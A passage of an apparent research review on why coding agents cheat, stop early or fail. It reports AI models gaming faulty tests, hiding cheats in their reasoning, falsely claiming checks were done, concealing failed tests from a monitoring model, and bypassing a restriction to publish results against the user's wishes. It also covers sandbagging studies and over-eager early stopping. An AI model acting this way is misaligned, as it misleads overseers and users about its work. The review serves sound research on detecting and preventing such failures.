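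In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at Meta with four other open models. They trained the models with a faulty check and used a stricter one to measure how many programs worked. When the prompt described the faulty check's flaws, the pass rate on that check rose during training, while the rate on the stricter check stayed near zero. Prompts that forbade cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it.

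Warnings worked much better in the planted-folder experiment, but the models received them after training. Here, training rewarded the models for breaking the prohibition, so they could learn to ignore it.

Both groups of researchers chose hard problems. Honest solutions were so rare that nearly all the reward in Hu's prompted experiment must have come from cheating. A model training on problems it can often solve would also often be rewarded for honest work, and might take longer to learn to cheat or never learn to.

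### A few cheating examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle in which the player combines a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Small models can often solve it. The model receives the numbers and target in one file and the test in another, and can edit both. It can find a correct answer, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The training reward depends only on the test, but the researchers can also check the answer against the original puzzle, so they can count exactly how often the model cheats.

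Eight models went through reinforcement learning on this task with no other preparation. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzle despite the faulty check.

The researchers then added a training stage that developers often use before reinforcement learning. They had a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, solve the puzzles, kept every solution that passed the test, and trained other models to reproduce them. About 1.2% of these solutions, roughly 190 out of 15,600, were cheats. After this stage, the models still almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had started to, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on over 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B, trained the same way, hardly ever cheated.

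Removing the cheating examples prevented the behaviour. The researchers compared this with several changes to the reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Change to training | Cheating | Honest success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 96% | Under 4% |
| Cheating examples removed beforehand | Near zero | About 78% |
| Lower reward for cheating | Below 20% | Kept improving |
| Mild instruction not to change the test | Below 20% | About 40% |
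| Strict instruction not to change the test | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Instruction to cheat, removed after training | Below 20% | Fell, then partly recovered |

The first two rows are strong evidence that a small number of examples determined whether the model cheated almost never or almost always, since the model and the reinforcement learning were the same in both. The strict instruction had the worst side effect, because the model stopped solving the puzzle altogether.

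Reducing the reward for cheating made the model cheat less, even though successful cheating was still rewarded. With a penalty of p, a successful cheat earned 1 − p, an honest solution earned 1, and a failed honest attempt earned nothing. An honest attempt therefore has the higher average reward only if its chance of solving the puzzle is greater than 1 − p. That threshold is 75% with the smallest penalty, 0.25, and 25% with the largest, 0.75. Larger penalties reduced cheating more. On much harder tasks, cheating might still earn a model more reward on average.

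In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share of cheats. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19% of the time when 5% of the examples were cheats, and about half the time when 10% or 20% were. But the same model had reached about 60% after reinforcement learning with no examples. The honest examples may have given it a better way to earn the reward.

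### Transfer to other tasks

Cheating learned on the number puzzle also appeared in ordinary programming. Khalifa and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and measured how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests had cheated. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after training on o4-mini's solutions and 17% after reinforcement learning, so most of the rise came from reinforcement learning.

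In the puzzle, models trained on o4-mini's solutions typically cheated by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval they wrote the answers to visible tests directly into their programs. This difference suggests that they had learned something more general than one way to cheat. A language model identified the cheating on HumanEval, but its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

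The puzzle takes a single reply, so it is very different from a long coding session. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks that took several turns and allowed cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on new programming problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions. The increase was small on similar tasks from larger software projects.

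Khursheed and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model good behaviour first would keep it from learning to cheat. They used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to train copies of the model to follow a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations. The copies still learned to cheat on coding tasks, and continuing to reward rule-following in conversations during the coding training made no difference. But on simple writing tasks with easily gamed scores, these copies cheated about half as often as the model without the rules, so some of the earlier training survived.

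Cheating can also spread to models that never trained with the faulty check. Hu and colleagues took a model that had learned to add the configuration file described above and showed other models ten of its programs that had passed the faulty check. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. This cheating is imitation of the context, as are the effects of an altered history. In a team of agents, one model's training can therefore change what the others do.

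The models' written reasoning often didn't show that they were cheating. Among models that learned about the flaws from documents, reasoning about cheats hid or disguised them about 30% of the time for Qwen models and almost 100% of the time for Llama and Gemma. Golechha and colleagues also saw models reason about an honest solution and then submit a cheat. Studies that classify failures by what a model writes about its motives could therefore miss a learned shortcut.

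### Penalties for length

Developers often penalise long outputs to save computing costs and prevent rambling. The toy reward model charged for tokens whether or not an attempt passed, so an agent could score higher by quitting. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common alternative that charges only successful attempts:

R = 1 − γL if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise,

where L is the length and γ sets the size of the penalty. As long as γL is below 1, quitting can never earn more than trying.

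An agent can still earn more reward by skipping a check, though. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 per million tokens. An agent that edits the tax code without testing it uses 0.8 million tokens and passes 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.80 × 0.84 = 0.672. Testing the edit raises the pass rate to 83% but uses another 0.2 million tokens, for an average reward of 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.664. Training would favour skipping the test, even though testing leads to more correct patches.

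GRPO can also magnify a small penalty. If two attempts both pass and earn rewards of 0.84 and 0.80, their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if one had passed with a reward of 1 and the other had failed with 0. On tasks the model nearly always solves, training may therefore push it mainly towards shorter attempts.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trained an agent to judge code over several turns, comes closest to showing that a length penalty reduces checking. Without length control, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens, while the median number of turns stayed at nine. The share of runs that ended without a result rose from 13.6% to 26.6%, and nearly all of those runs ran out of time.

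With a constant penalty, the median length fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200 and then to 12,900. The average reward peaked at 0.777 when the median was 17,200 tokens and slipped to 0.755 at 12,900, while the number of turns dropped from 10 to 7. The penalty first removed wasted work and then seems to have removed useful checks. The drop in reward was small, and it appeared as training continued, so the shorter length may not be its only cause. In response, the researchers switched the penalty on and off during training.

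*DLER* (2025) found that training can also leave a model using far fewer tokens than it is allowed. The researchers cut off answers at a maximum length, which gave many unfinished answers a reward of zero. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model's answers settled at about 2,000. *DLER* attributes this to the model adapting too closely to easy problems that it could already solve in a short answer. When the researchers balanced the training by selecting problems according to the rewards they produced, the model's answers first got shorter and then grew to use the full limit. The choice of training problems, as well as the limit itself, can therefore lead a model to leave tokens unused. The experiment tested single answers, so the result may not apply to agents deciding when to stop.

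Too strong a length penalty can remove reasoning entirely. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that suggests shopping searches. Under a fixed length penalty, the model briefly did well with almost no visible reasoning, but further training with the penalty made its suggestions less relevant to the user. The report notes that a short output might mean the request was obvious, or that the model guessed a popular search without using the information it had.

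Other experiments found that limiting length did little harm or even helped. *LACONIC* (2026) trained a small mathematics model with average budgets of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and reported that it matched or exceeded the rewards of other length-control methods while using fewer tokens. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without the length penalty padded its final answers, which grew much longer while the reasoning before them hardly grew. The larger experiments in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared a length penalty with interrupting the model to request a final answer. Switching from interruptions to the penalty did not improve performance.

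The effect seems to depend on how the penalty works and what the task requires. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives a model several problems and one shared token budget. The model loses reward only if it fails to solve them, not for each token it uses. It can therefore check its work when the budget allows, although a long check on one problem can leave too few tokens for another.

### Training an agent to manage its context

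Training can also teach an agent to make better use of limited space in its context window. In *ContextBudget*, the agent answers sets of questions by searching for information. Before loading each search result, it sees how much space remains and how long the result is, but not the result's contents. It can then leave its history unchanged or summarise part or all of it.

The reward measures how closely the answers match the correct ones, but it falls to zero if the history ever exceeds the budget. During training, the researchers gradually reduced the budget from 8,000 tokens to 4,000. They trained only on pairs of questions, then tested the agent on sets of up to 32. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B with a budget of 8,000 tokens. The maximum score equals the number of questions.

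| Agent | 2 questions | 16 questions | 32 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summaries | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Automatic summary when full | 0.92 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Chooses its own summaries, untrained | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Chooses its own summaries, trained | 1.03 | 6.26 | 4.55 |

Without training, giving the agent control of its history made it worse on smaller sets of questions. With training, it did better than the other agents on every set. It was still far from reliable, scoring 4.55 out of 32 (14%) on the 32-question set. On BrowseComp-Plus, a harder search test, the trained agent scored 14.7%, compared with 13.7% for the agent with automatic summaries.

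The agent needed both information about its budget and a way to act on it. Removing this information lowered the trained Qwen2.5-7B agent's scores, but adding it to a different search agent that could not summarise its history barely helped. A token counter may therefore do little for an agent that has not learned how to respond to it.

The way the token budget changed during training also affected scores. With a constant budget of 8,000 tokens, the smaller model scored 0.97 on pairs of questions and 1.32 on sets of 32. With a gradually shrinking budget, it scored 0.91 on pairs and 2.94 on sets of 32, so training for long tasks slightly reduced its performance on short ones. Switching randomly between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens gave the worst results.

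Unlike Kimi K3, the trained 7B agent did not learn to summarise too early, even though its reward fell to zero on overflow, which might have encouraged this. Compared with MEM1, an earlier agent that updates its summary at every step, it summarised less often on small sets of questions and more often on large ones. Wu and colleagues showed that training can produce more flexible context management, at least on search tasks with very small budgets.

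### Rewards for intermediate steps

A process reward gives credit for steps along the way as well as for the result:

total reward = final reward + λ × (sum of the scores for each step),

where λ sets how much the steps count. For the tax bug, an agent might earn extra credit for writing a test that fails before its edit and passes afterwards. Training could then favour an honest failed attempt over one that skipped the test. As with the compliance score, though, a useless test might earn the credit too.

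Some training methods reward a model for including reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning says. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains a search agent to work with different budgets and bases part of the reward on whether the agent reasons before each search. Hu and colleagues rewarded models for writing a reasoning section before their code. The models that hid their cheating also earned this reward, so rewarding a step does not ensure that it is useful or honest.

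The penalty in *Countdown-Code* offers better evidence because it applied to a specific forbidden action. A model can cheat on that puzzle only by changing the supplied numbers, target or test, which software can detect by comparing files. With larger penalties, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of cheating on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%, even though cheating there took a different form from the kind penalized in training.

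Scoring the model's reasoning is riskier. Khursheed and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor detected cheating much more often when it could read a model's reasoning. But training the model to satisfy the monitor taught it to hide its intentions. Rewarding plans that look sensible could likewise teach an agent to write better plans without following them.

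### Models with unpublished training

These experiments show that faulty checks and cheating examples can cause shortcuts, but not that either caused the shortcuts in a particular commercial model. Gui suggested that models search for hidden answers because their training tasks leaked answers, and two developers have reported leaks of this kind. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models copied existing solutions from their training environments, and the developers removed old project histories and leftover copies of the code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports similar behaviour in early experiments. Its developers added training examples to discourage it and used another agent to look for remaining leaks.

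Leaks therefore occur in real training, and models exploit them, but this does not show that leaks caused the searches in Gui's study. The experiments on length penalties did not measure Kimi K3's early compaction, so they do not show that such penalties caused it.

A model's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to its training, because a model that rarely cheats may have trained on the same faulty tasks as one that often does. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models from two families that trained on examples of exploits. When nobody asked them to look for exploits, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B stayed honest after the same preparation that led Qwen2.5-7B to cheat on almost every puzzle.

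## Reports from agents in use

Most experiments on agent failures use artificial tasks or small models. People who use agents at work see failures in real projects, in sessions that can last for days. Their reports show which failures cause trouble, but are weaker evidence than experiments about why the failures happen, because the model, the harness and the task often change at the same time.

### Complaints about a lazy GPT-4

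In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, had become "lazy". In *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy*, Griffin (2023) described people who asked for code, got a fragment, and were told to fill in the rest themselves.

In response to complaints that ChatGPT was "lazy", OpenAI said it had not updated the model, GPT-4 Turbo, since 11 November, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. The company added that a fault might affect only some prompts and take a long time to notice. The complaints could still have been right, because GPT-4 Turbo was new and may have been more prone to partial answers than its predecessor from the start.

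Some users guessed that the model was imitating people who slow down before the winter holidays. Rob Lynch, head of product at a legal data company, tested the idea and got longer replies when the prompt gave the month as May rather than December. CIO Dive reported that some others had trouble reproducing his result. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an update and said the model "should now be much less lazy" (Fortune, 2024). The complaints were anecdotes with no shared measure, so we can't tell from them how common partial answers were or how much the update helped.

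### When the product changes and the model does not

Users of Claude Code made similar complaints in early 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users said Claude Code felt less intelligent |
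| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation for two models |

The effort setting controls how much a model thinks. Anthropic lowered the default because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could raise the setting, but most kept the default, even after Anthropic added notices about it. Someone comparing the agent's work in February and March could therefore have seen a decline even though the model's weights had not changed. If an agent does the missing work at a higher effort setting, the model was already capable of it.

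Because of the bug, the agent continued to act with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. A person labelling those runs would probably have attributed them to a forgetful model rather than to the bug. Between 26 March and 7 April, a user could have been affected by both the bug and the lower effort setting. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the complaints at first. Willison (2026) concluded on his blog that the models themselves were not to blame, but he was relying on Anthropic's account.

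### Five failures from 5,600 sessions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 with a *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's tests and known problems. It describes five failures from the company's own work, which staff flagged by hand in a sample of about 5,600 sessions.

| Task | What the agent did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Watch proposed code changes until they passed all checks | Said it was monitoring them when nothing was running | Turns 1,330 to 2,740 |
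| Explain how a program decides who may use which models | Kept proposing a function that the user had ruled out | Turns 1,098 to 1,104 |
| Identify the model that produced a dataset | Presented a guess as something it had verified | Turn 58 |
| Show the selected dictation language in an app | Left out one part of the app because of an unchecked assumption | Turns 44 to 88 |
| Test a change to billing | Announced success without looking at the billing output | Turn 1,082 |

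Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate the model's shortcomings and does not say how many others its staff flagged or overlooked, so dividing five by 5,600 would not give a failure rate.

The billing failure is the clearest case of early stopping. The user wanted the agent to run a scan and then check that the resulting charges were correct. Over a three-day session, the agent had to fix expired credentials and several other problems to get the scan to run. When the scan finished, the agent reported its status and asked whether the user needed anything else, without checking the charges. It had mentioned the billing output in its to-do lists more than once, so it had kept track of the goal earlier, but getting the scan to work had apparently replaced that goal.

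The monitoring failed for several reasons. The helper agents that were supposed to watch the code exited after one exchange, and a later version of the monitoring read the wrong source of information. Besides these technical faults, the agent kept reporting, without checking, that monitoring was running, and it repeatedly broke a rule about this that it had written in its own notes.

Three of the five failures came after more than a thousand turns, and the other two came within the first hundred. We can't tell whether failures were more common late in a session without knowing how long the 5,600 sessions usually were.

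People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release also complained that it stopped early. It often paused to ask unnecessary questions and sometimes told the user to go to bed. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the card's alignment chapter with internal discussions. Its review mentioned a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as a principled limitation. The review gives no figures, but Anthropic called it broadly reasonable.

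In one monitored run, the harness used a second language model to check the work of the agent, Opus 4.8, and keep it from stopping too soon. When the check rejected the work because tests were failing, Opus 4.8 concluded that the check was wrong and tried to keep signs of the failed tests out of the part of the record that the second model would read. Anthropic describes attempts to get past such checks as very rare.

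### Low rates in tests, complaints in use

Anthropic also measured related behaviour in designed tests. In one, the model had to summarise the work in a recorded coding session that had not fully succeeded. Tests might be failing, for example, or a requested feature might be missing. Opus 4.8 left out the important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview.

Another test checked how thoroughly the model investigated by asking it to trace a value through a small program in which one function silently changed that value. Opus 4.8 never gave a wrong answer, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did 25% of the time. A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test is larger. Even so, a model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 problems in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰).

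In a third test, the model analysed data with a few faulty entries, using code that handled them badly, for example by counting broken measurements as zero. The most common failure was to notice the problem but report the resulting numbers without mentioning it. Opus 4.5 was especially prone to this, and Opus 4.8 never did it. Since the model had noticed the fault, the failure didn't come from an inability to find it. Anthropic therefore argues that, as models improve, many failures that once reflected a lack of ability are better understood as failures of alignment, meaning that the model doesn't act as its developers intend.

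These rates may not carry over to long work. Anthropic calls the tests simple "toy" evaluations and notes that they use short contexts, whereas the failures are most likely in long ones. In the summary test, the model also described work it had not done itself, which may be easier to criticise than its own.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that in simulated scenarios the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished. In real internal work, however, Anthropic found that the model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to verify important claims or ignored key instructions. A model can improve on its predecessors and still do these things often enough for daily users to notice. The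 card gives no rate for the failures in internal work, so readers cannot compare them directly with the simulated results.

Mythos 5.1 may also have stopped too early in a test based on real engineering problems at Anthropic. It did slightly worse than Opus 5, perhaps partly because it tended to run shorter investigations with the same token budget. Anthropic doubts that this affected its score much.

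### Models that keep trying

An agent that never stops early can also cause problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their environment. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around the restriction.

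In one evaluation, the user told a new model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting past a restriction to publish them. Earlier models gave up on publishing. A measure that counted giving up as failure would have scored the new model higher, even though the earlier models did what the user wanted.

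OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring of whole runs, and later restored limited access. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it within its instructions for longer, though OpenAI gives no figures. This result doesn't show whether the model originally lacked the skill or had it and didn't use it enough, since training could have fixed either problem.

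*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer.

### What a human intervention reveals

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The data come from OpenAI's own research staff and cover six months. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

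The percentage covers only successful tasks, so it does not show how often agents succeed. Suppose agents complete 30 of 100 tasks alone and 40 with help, and fail the other 30. Interventions would then occur in 57% of the successes (40 of 70). If the agents completed 3 tasks alone and 4 with help, and failed the other 93, the share would still be 57%.

OpenAI concludes that agents still need a lot of steering, but it does not break the interventions down by kind. Suppose the shop's agent fixes the double tax charge for domestic orders and stops. If the engineer writes "carry on" and the agent then fixes foreign orders too, it could have finished but stopped early. If she has to explain how foreign tax works, the agent may have lacked knowledge, or it may not have looked for the answer in the code. She might also ask for a new feature, which would not mean the agent had failed. All three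 messages could count as interventions.

An intervention also does not show that the agent would have failed without it, since an engineer might correct a mistake the agent was about to find by running the tests. Researchers could test this by resuming runs from just before each intervention with the person's actual message, with only "carry on", or with no message. If "carry on" worked as well as the actual message, the agent had not needed the information in it. If only the actual message worked, the agent probably lacked something the person supplied, such as a fact or a better idea.

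### Who selects the evidence

Companies decide which incidents to publish, and their reasons differ. Anthropic presents the five failures of Opus 4.8 as support for its judgement that the model cannot replace its researchers, one of the questions in its safety policy. This gives Anthropic a reason to choose striking failures. The designed tests appear in a chapter on how well the model behaves, where Anthropic emphasises the model's improvement over earlier ones. Neither the failures nor the tests are a random sample of ordinary work. Company staff also use agents differently from most customers, often with unreleased models and internal tools.

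The results also depend on who or what detects the failures. Users notice a missing feature more easily than a check that the agent skipped without consequence. An AI system that judges success may accept a false report of completion, which would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

Outside investigators reduce the conflict of interest but still depend on the company. Wijk and colleagues worked from records that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. There were so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

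Developers also publish little about how they train these models, so outsiders cannot check whether training taught an agent to stop early. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, according to The Decoder. Such investigations would link reports from use to the kind of evidence that training experiments provide.

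### Where the reports match the experiments

OpenAI's finding that models retain instructions less well on long runs matches the experiments in which accuracy falls as the history grows. The agent that kept proposing a rejected function resembles the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, which repeated errors from a failed attempt even when they had recognized it as wrong. In both cases, the model acknowledged the mistake, but the earlier answer stayed in its context and kept influencing its output.

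The reports of early stopping are harder to match with an experiment. Cognition linked early stopping to the model's estimate of its remaining context, but Anthropic did not mention this link in its account of Opus 4.8. The model may have stopped because it misjudged how much context it had left, because training had taught it to check in with users, or for some other reason.

Some evidence on shortcuts comes from training rather than real use. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records from Opus 4.8's training and found that in about 0.1% of episodes the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. This shows a commercial model attending to the score, as the experiments with faulty checks would predict. It is also consistent with METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for its time horizon to be estimated reliably.

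Opus 4.8 rarely searched for hidden answers in Gui's study, even though it had trained in environments that leaked them. According to the same review, Anthropic saw the model recover reference solutions from project histories during training, as earlier models had done. Later training may have discouraged the habit, or the leaks may have been too rare to establish it.

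## How to tell a capacity limit from a trained tendency

The record of a single failed run usually fits several explanations. If the shop's agent fixes the tax bug for domestic orders and stops, it may be unable to fix foreign orders, it may predict that it will run out of room, or training may have taught it to hand work back early. Researchers can separate these explanations by running the task again, usually with one condition changed, and comparing the results. Eight such tests, ranging from an unchanged rerun to slight retraining of the model, cover most of the causes proposed so far.

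### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the ability someone has, from performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with a student who does well on a test by cheating and another who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety. According to the paper, people who study language models use the distinction almost entirely to question good results, although it gives just as much reason to question bad ones.

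*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists conditions that can hide a model's competence, such as prompt format, context length and output restrictions. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, because people often get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposed that a language model's competence might lie in the probabilities it gives to different texts, and its performance in how it responds to a prompt. With an open model, a researcher could check how probable "run the tests" was when the agent announced that it had finished. A high probability would mean that a small change might have kept the agent working, but it would not show that the agent could have completed the next hundred steps.

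When an agent performs worse than it can, the harness or the budget may be the cause, so attributing the gap to a trained tendency requires separate evidence about its training.

### Why success shows more than failure

Getting a model to do something with a prompt shows that it can, but a failed prompt is much weaker evidence that it can't. As Nordby (2025) points out in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, a different prompt might work.

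Researchers can measure how much a model's failures understate its abilities by using models whose abilities they already know. They train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the hidden ability without the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover it. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably, when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only judge the model's answers.

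In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some with hidden abilities, and a second team tried to identify the models with hidden abilities. Prompting did not reliably bring out these abilities, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task did so in every affected model. With prompting alone, the second team could have mistaken a hidden ability for a missing one.

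A technique that works on one model can fail on another. Taylor and colleagues report that training models not to refuse requests recovered hidden abilities in earlier work, including that of Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) in *The Elicitation Game*, but that the same kind of training did not work on their own models. These experiments may still make elicitation look easier than it is, because an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a model fails to use for some other reason.

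If a change could have taught the agent how to do the task, success after that change doesn't show that the agent already had the ability. A worked demonstration could teach an agent to fix the sales tax bug, but a sentence about the remaining budget hardly could, because it contains nothing about sales tax.

### Repeating the task

If an agent fails a task but succeeds on an identical second attempt, it had the skill to succeed, unless it cheated or guessed. Repeating the task also shows how much results vary by chance, which every other test needs as a baseline.

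Lee's data include three attempts for each combination of model and task. All three attempts succeeded in 12.5% of the combinations, all three failed in 65%, and the results were mixed in 22.5%. Lee regards the mixed results as failures of reliability and the constant failures as a sign of missing capability.

Three failures are weak evidence of a capacity limit. If an agent completes a task 10% of the time, the chance that it fails every attempt drops below 5% only at 29 attempts. Even constant failure doesn't prove a capacity limit, because a strong trained tendency would also produce it. If training has taught an agent to stop after the first successful test, it may stop there in every run.

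Mixed results show that an agent can sometimes do the task, but not that it can do it reliably. An agent that fixes the tax bug in one of ten attempts may still be unable to reach nine in ten. If no change to the prompt, budget or harness can raise the success rate, the low reliability is itself a capacity limit.

### Changing the believed budget

Cognition offered the model a larger context window but kept the same cap on use, which changed the model's apparent token budget without changing how many tokens it could use. Before using this test, researchers have to check that the task fits in the remaining context. If the tax bug needs another 50,000 tokens and only 30,000 remain, it is sensible for the agent to stop and write a note for its successor.

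Varying the real room and the stated room separately distinguishes a false belief from a real limit.

| Room stated to the agent | Real room of 200,000 tokens | Real room of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens | The ordinary run | Shows the effect of real room alone |
| 1 million tokens | Shows the effect of belief alone | Shows the effect of both |

If the agent finishes only when it is told it has more context space, it was stopping because it expected to run out. If it finishes only when it actually has more space, it was reaching a real capacity limit. The harness must handle both versions the same way, because compacting the history at different points would introduce another difference between them.

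Real limits are common in published tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the token limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, from a typical 64,000 to 5 million. More tokens substantially improved results on that test and on others in mathematics, command-line work and cybersecurity, and newer models usually reached higher scores with the larger budgets.

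The result is harder to interpret when a larger token budget makes no difference. The model may have reached a capacity limit, or something else may have kept it from using the extra tokens, such as a time limit, a cap on turns or poor context management. McFadyen and colleagues also note that longer runs can make performance worse.

An agent told that it has plenty of room may also take this as a request to be thorough. Researchers can check this with a group that is told only to "keep working until the task is complete". If that group improves just as much, the results give no particular reason to blame a false belief that room was running out.

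### Cleaning the history and restating the plan

Researchers can test whether an agent's earlier mistakes are making its later work worse by removing them from a saved run and having the agent continue from there. If the agent does no better, the remaining work may be too hard for it, or the harmful part of the history may still be there.

The main danger is that a correction gives away part of the solution. Suppose the shop's agent blamed the wrong file for the double tax charge. Replacing that step with a search of the right file also reveals where the bug is. Researchers can avoid this by deleting the mistaken step without replacing it. They also need a comparison run in which they delete an equally long but harmless passage, since a shorter history can help by itself.

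Restating the plan checks whether an instruction has stopped affecting what the agent does. If the agent writes the missing reproduction test after a reminder, it was able to write one. If it still leaves the test out, forgetting becomes less likely, but the agent may be unable to write the test or may have learned to skip it.

A reminder can also help by making the agent think more. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a version of Codex that had to stop and report its difficulties before continuing. In every comparison on two benchmarks, this version used more cost-weighted tokens than the ordinary one. The extra thinking may explain some of the better results, but the better results could also explain the extra tokens, because an agent that reaches more levels of a game has more work to do. A fair control would interrupt the agent equally often with a neutral question.

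### Enforcing the plan and asking for full effort

One test is to add code that requires the step the agent keeps skipping. If the shop's agent writes a proper reproduction test when a hook requires one, it is able to write one, though this doesn't explain why it skipped the step before. If it writes a useless test, it may lack the skill, or it may only have learned to satisfy the check.

This hook only refuses an action, but other forms of enforcement also divide up the task or allow several attempts. In the household simulation used by Oota and colleagues, three retries of the enforced hierarchy raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 84.0% to 96.3%. Because extra attempts alone can produce a large gain, a fair comparison must give the unenforced agent the same number of attempts and tokens.

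A simpler test is to ask for full effort. The engineer could write, "Fix every affected kind of order, run the full test suite and continue until it passes." If the agent does so, its usual behaviour fell short of what it could do. But the instruction also defines more exactly what counts as finished, which may explain some of the improvement. To separate the effect of asking for effort from that of clearer requirements, researchers could give two groups of agents the same list of requirements and ask only one group to work as hard as possible.

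McFadyen and colleagues tested something similar by letting models continue after submitting an answer. They prompted the models to refine the answer or try a different approach, and in one of two conditions they also told them whether the answer was correct. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark where they studied this, so a model's first answer was often not the best it could produce.

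Some of that gain may come from having more chances to be right. Feedback also gives the model information it would not have in ordinary work, and it mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and a set of software bugs. The version without feedback is a better test of early stopping.

### Closing the shortcut

If an agent passes by deleting a failing test, researchers can't tell from its score whether it could have fixed the bug. They can make the test files read-only, remove a leaked answer or penalise the shortcut, then run the task again. If the agent now solves the task honestly, it was already able to do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have used up its budget looking for another shortcut.

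A stricter check can also help an honest agent if the agent can read it. Adding a test for foreign orders makes it harder to pass with a partial fix, but the agent also learns from it that foreign orders matter. Keeping the test hidden and the instructions unchanged avoids this. A warning against cheating may instead alert the model that someone is watching.

### Training the model lightly

The last test changes the model's weights. If a little training restores a missing behaviour, the ability was probably already there. But training is also how models acquire skills, and the scores before and after may look the same in both cases. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much the model had to absorb from the training data:

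excess description length = sum over the examples of (loss before training on the example − final loss).

The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions, and it is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability. The final loss is the average loss on new examples after training.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 2.2 bits per example and end at 0.2. The first has a loss of 2.2 on its first example, 1.2 on its second and 0.2 on the rest, so it has absorbed 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, and its loss averages 1 bit above its final value, so it has absorbed about 1,000 bits. This suggests that the first model already had the ability and that the second had to learn it.

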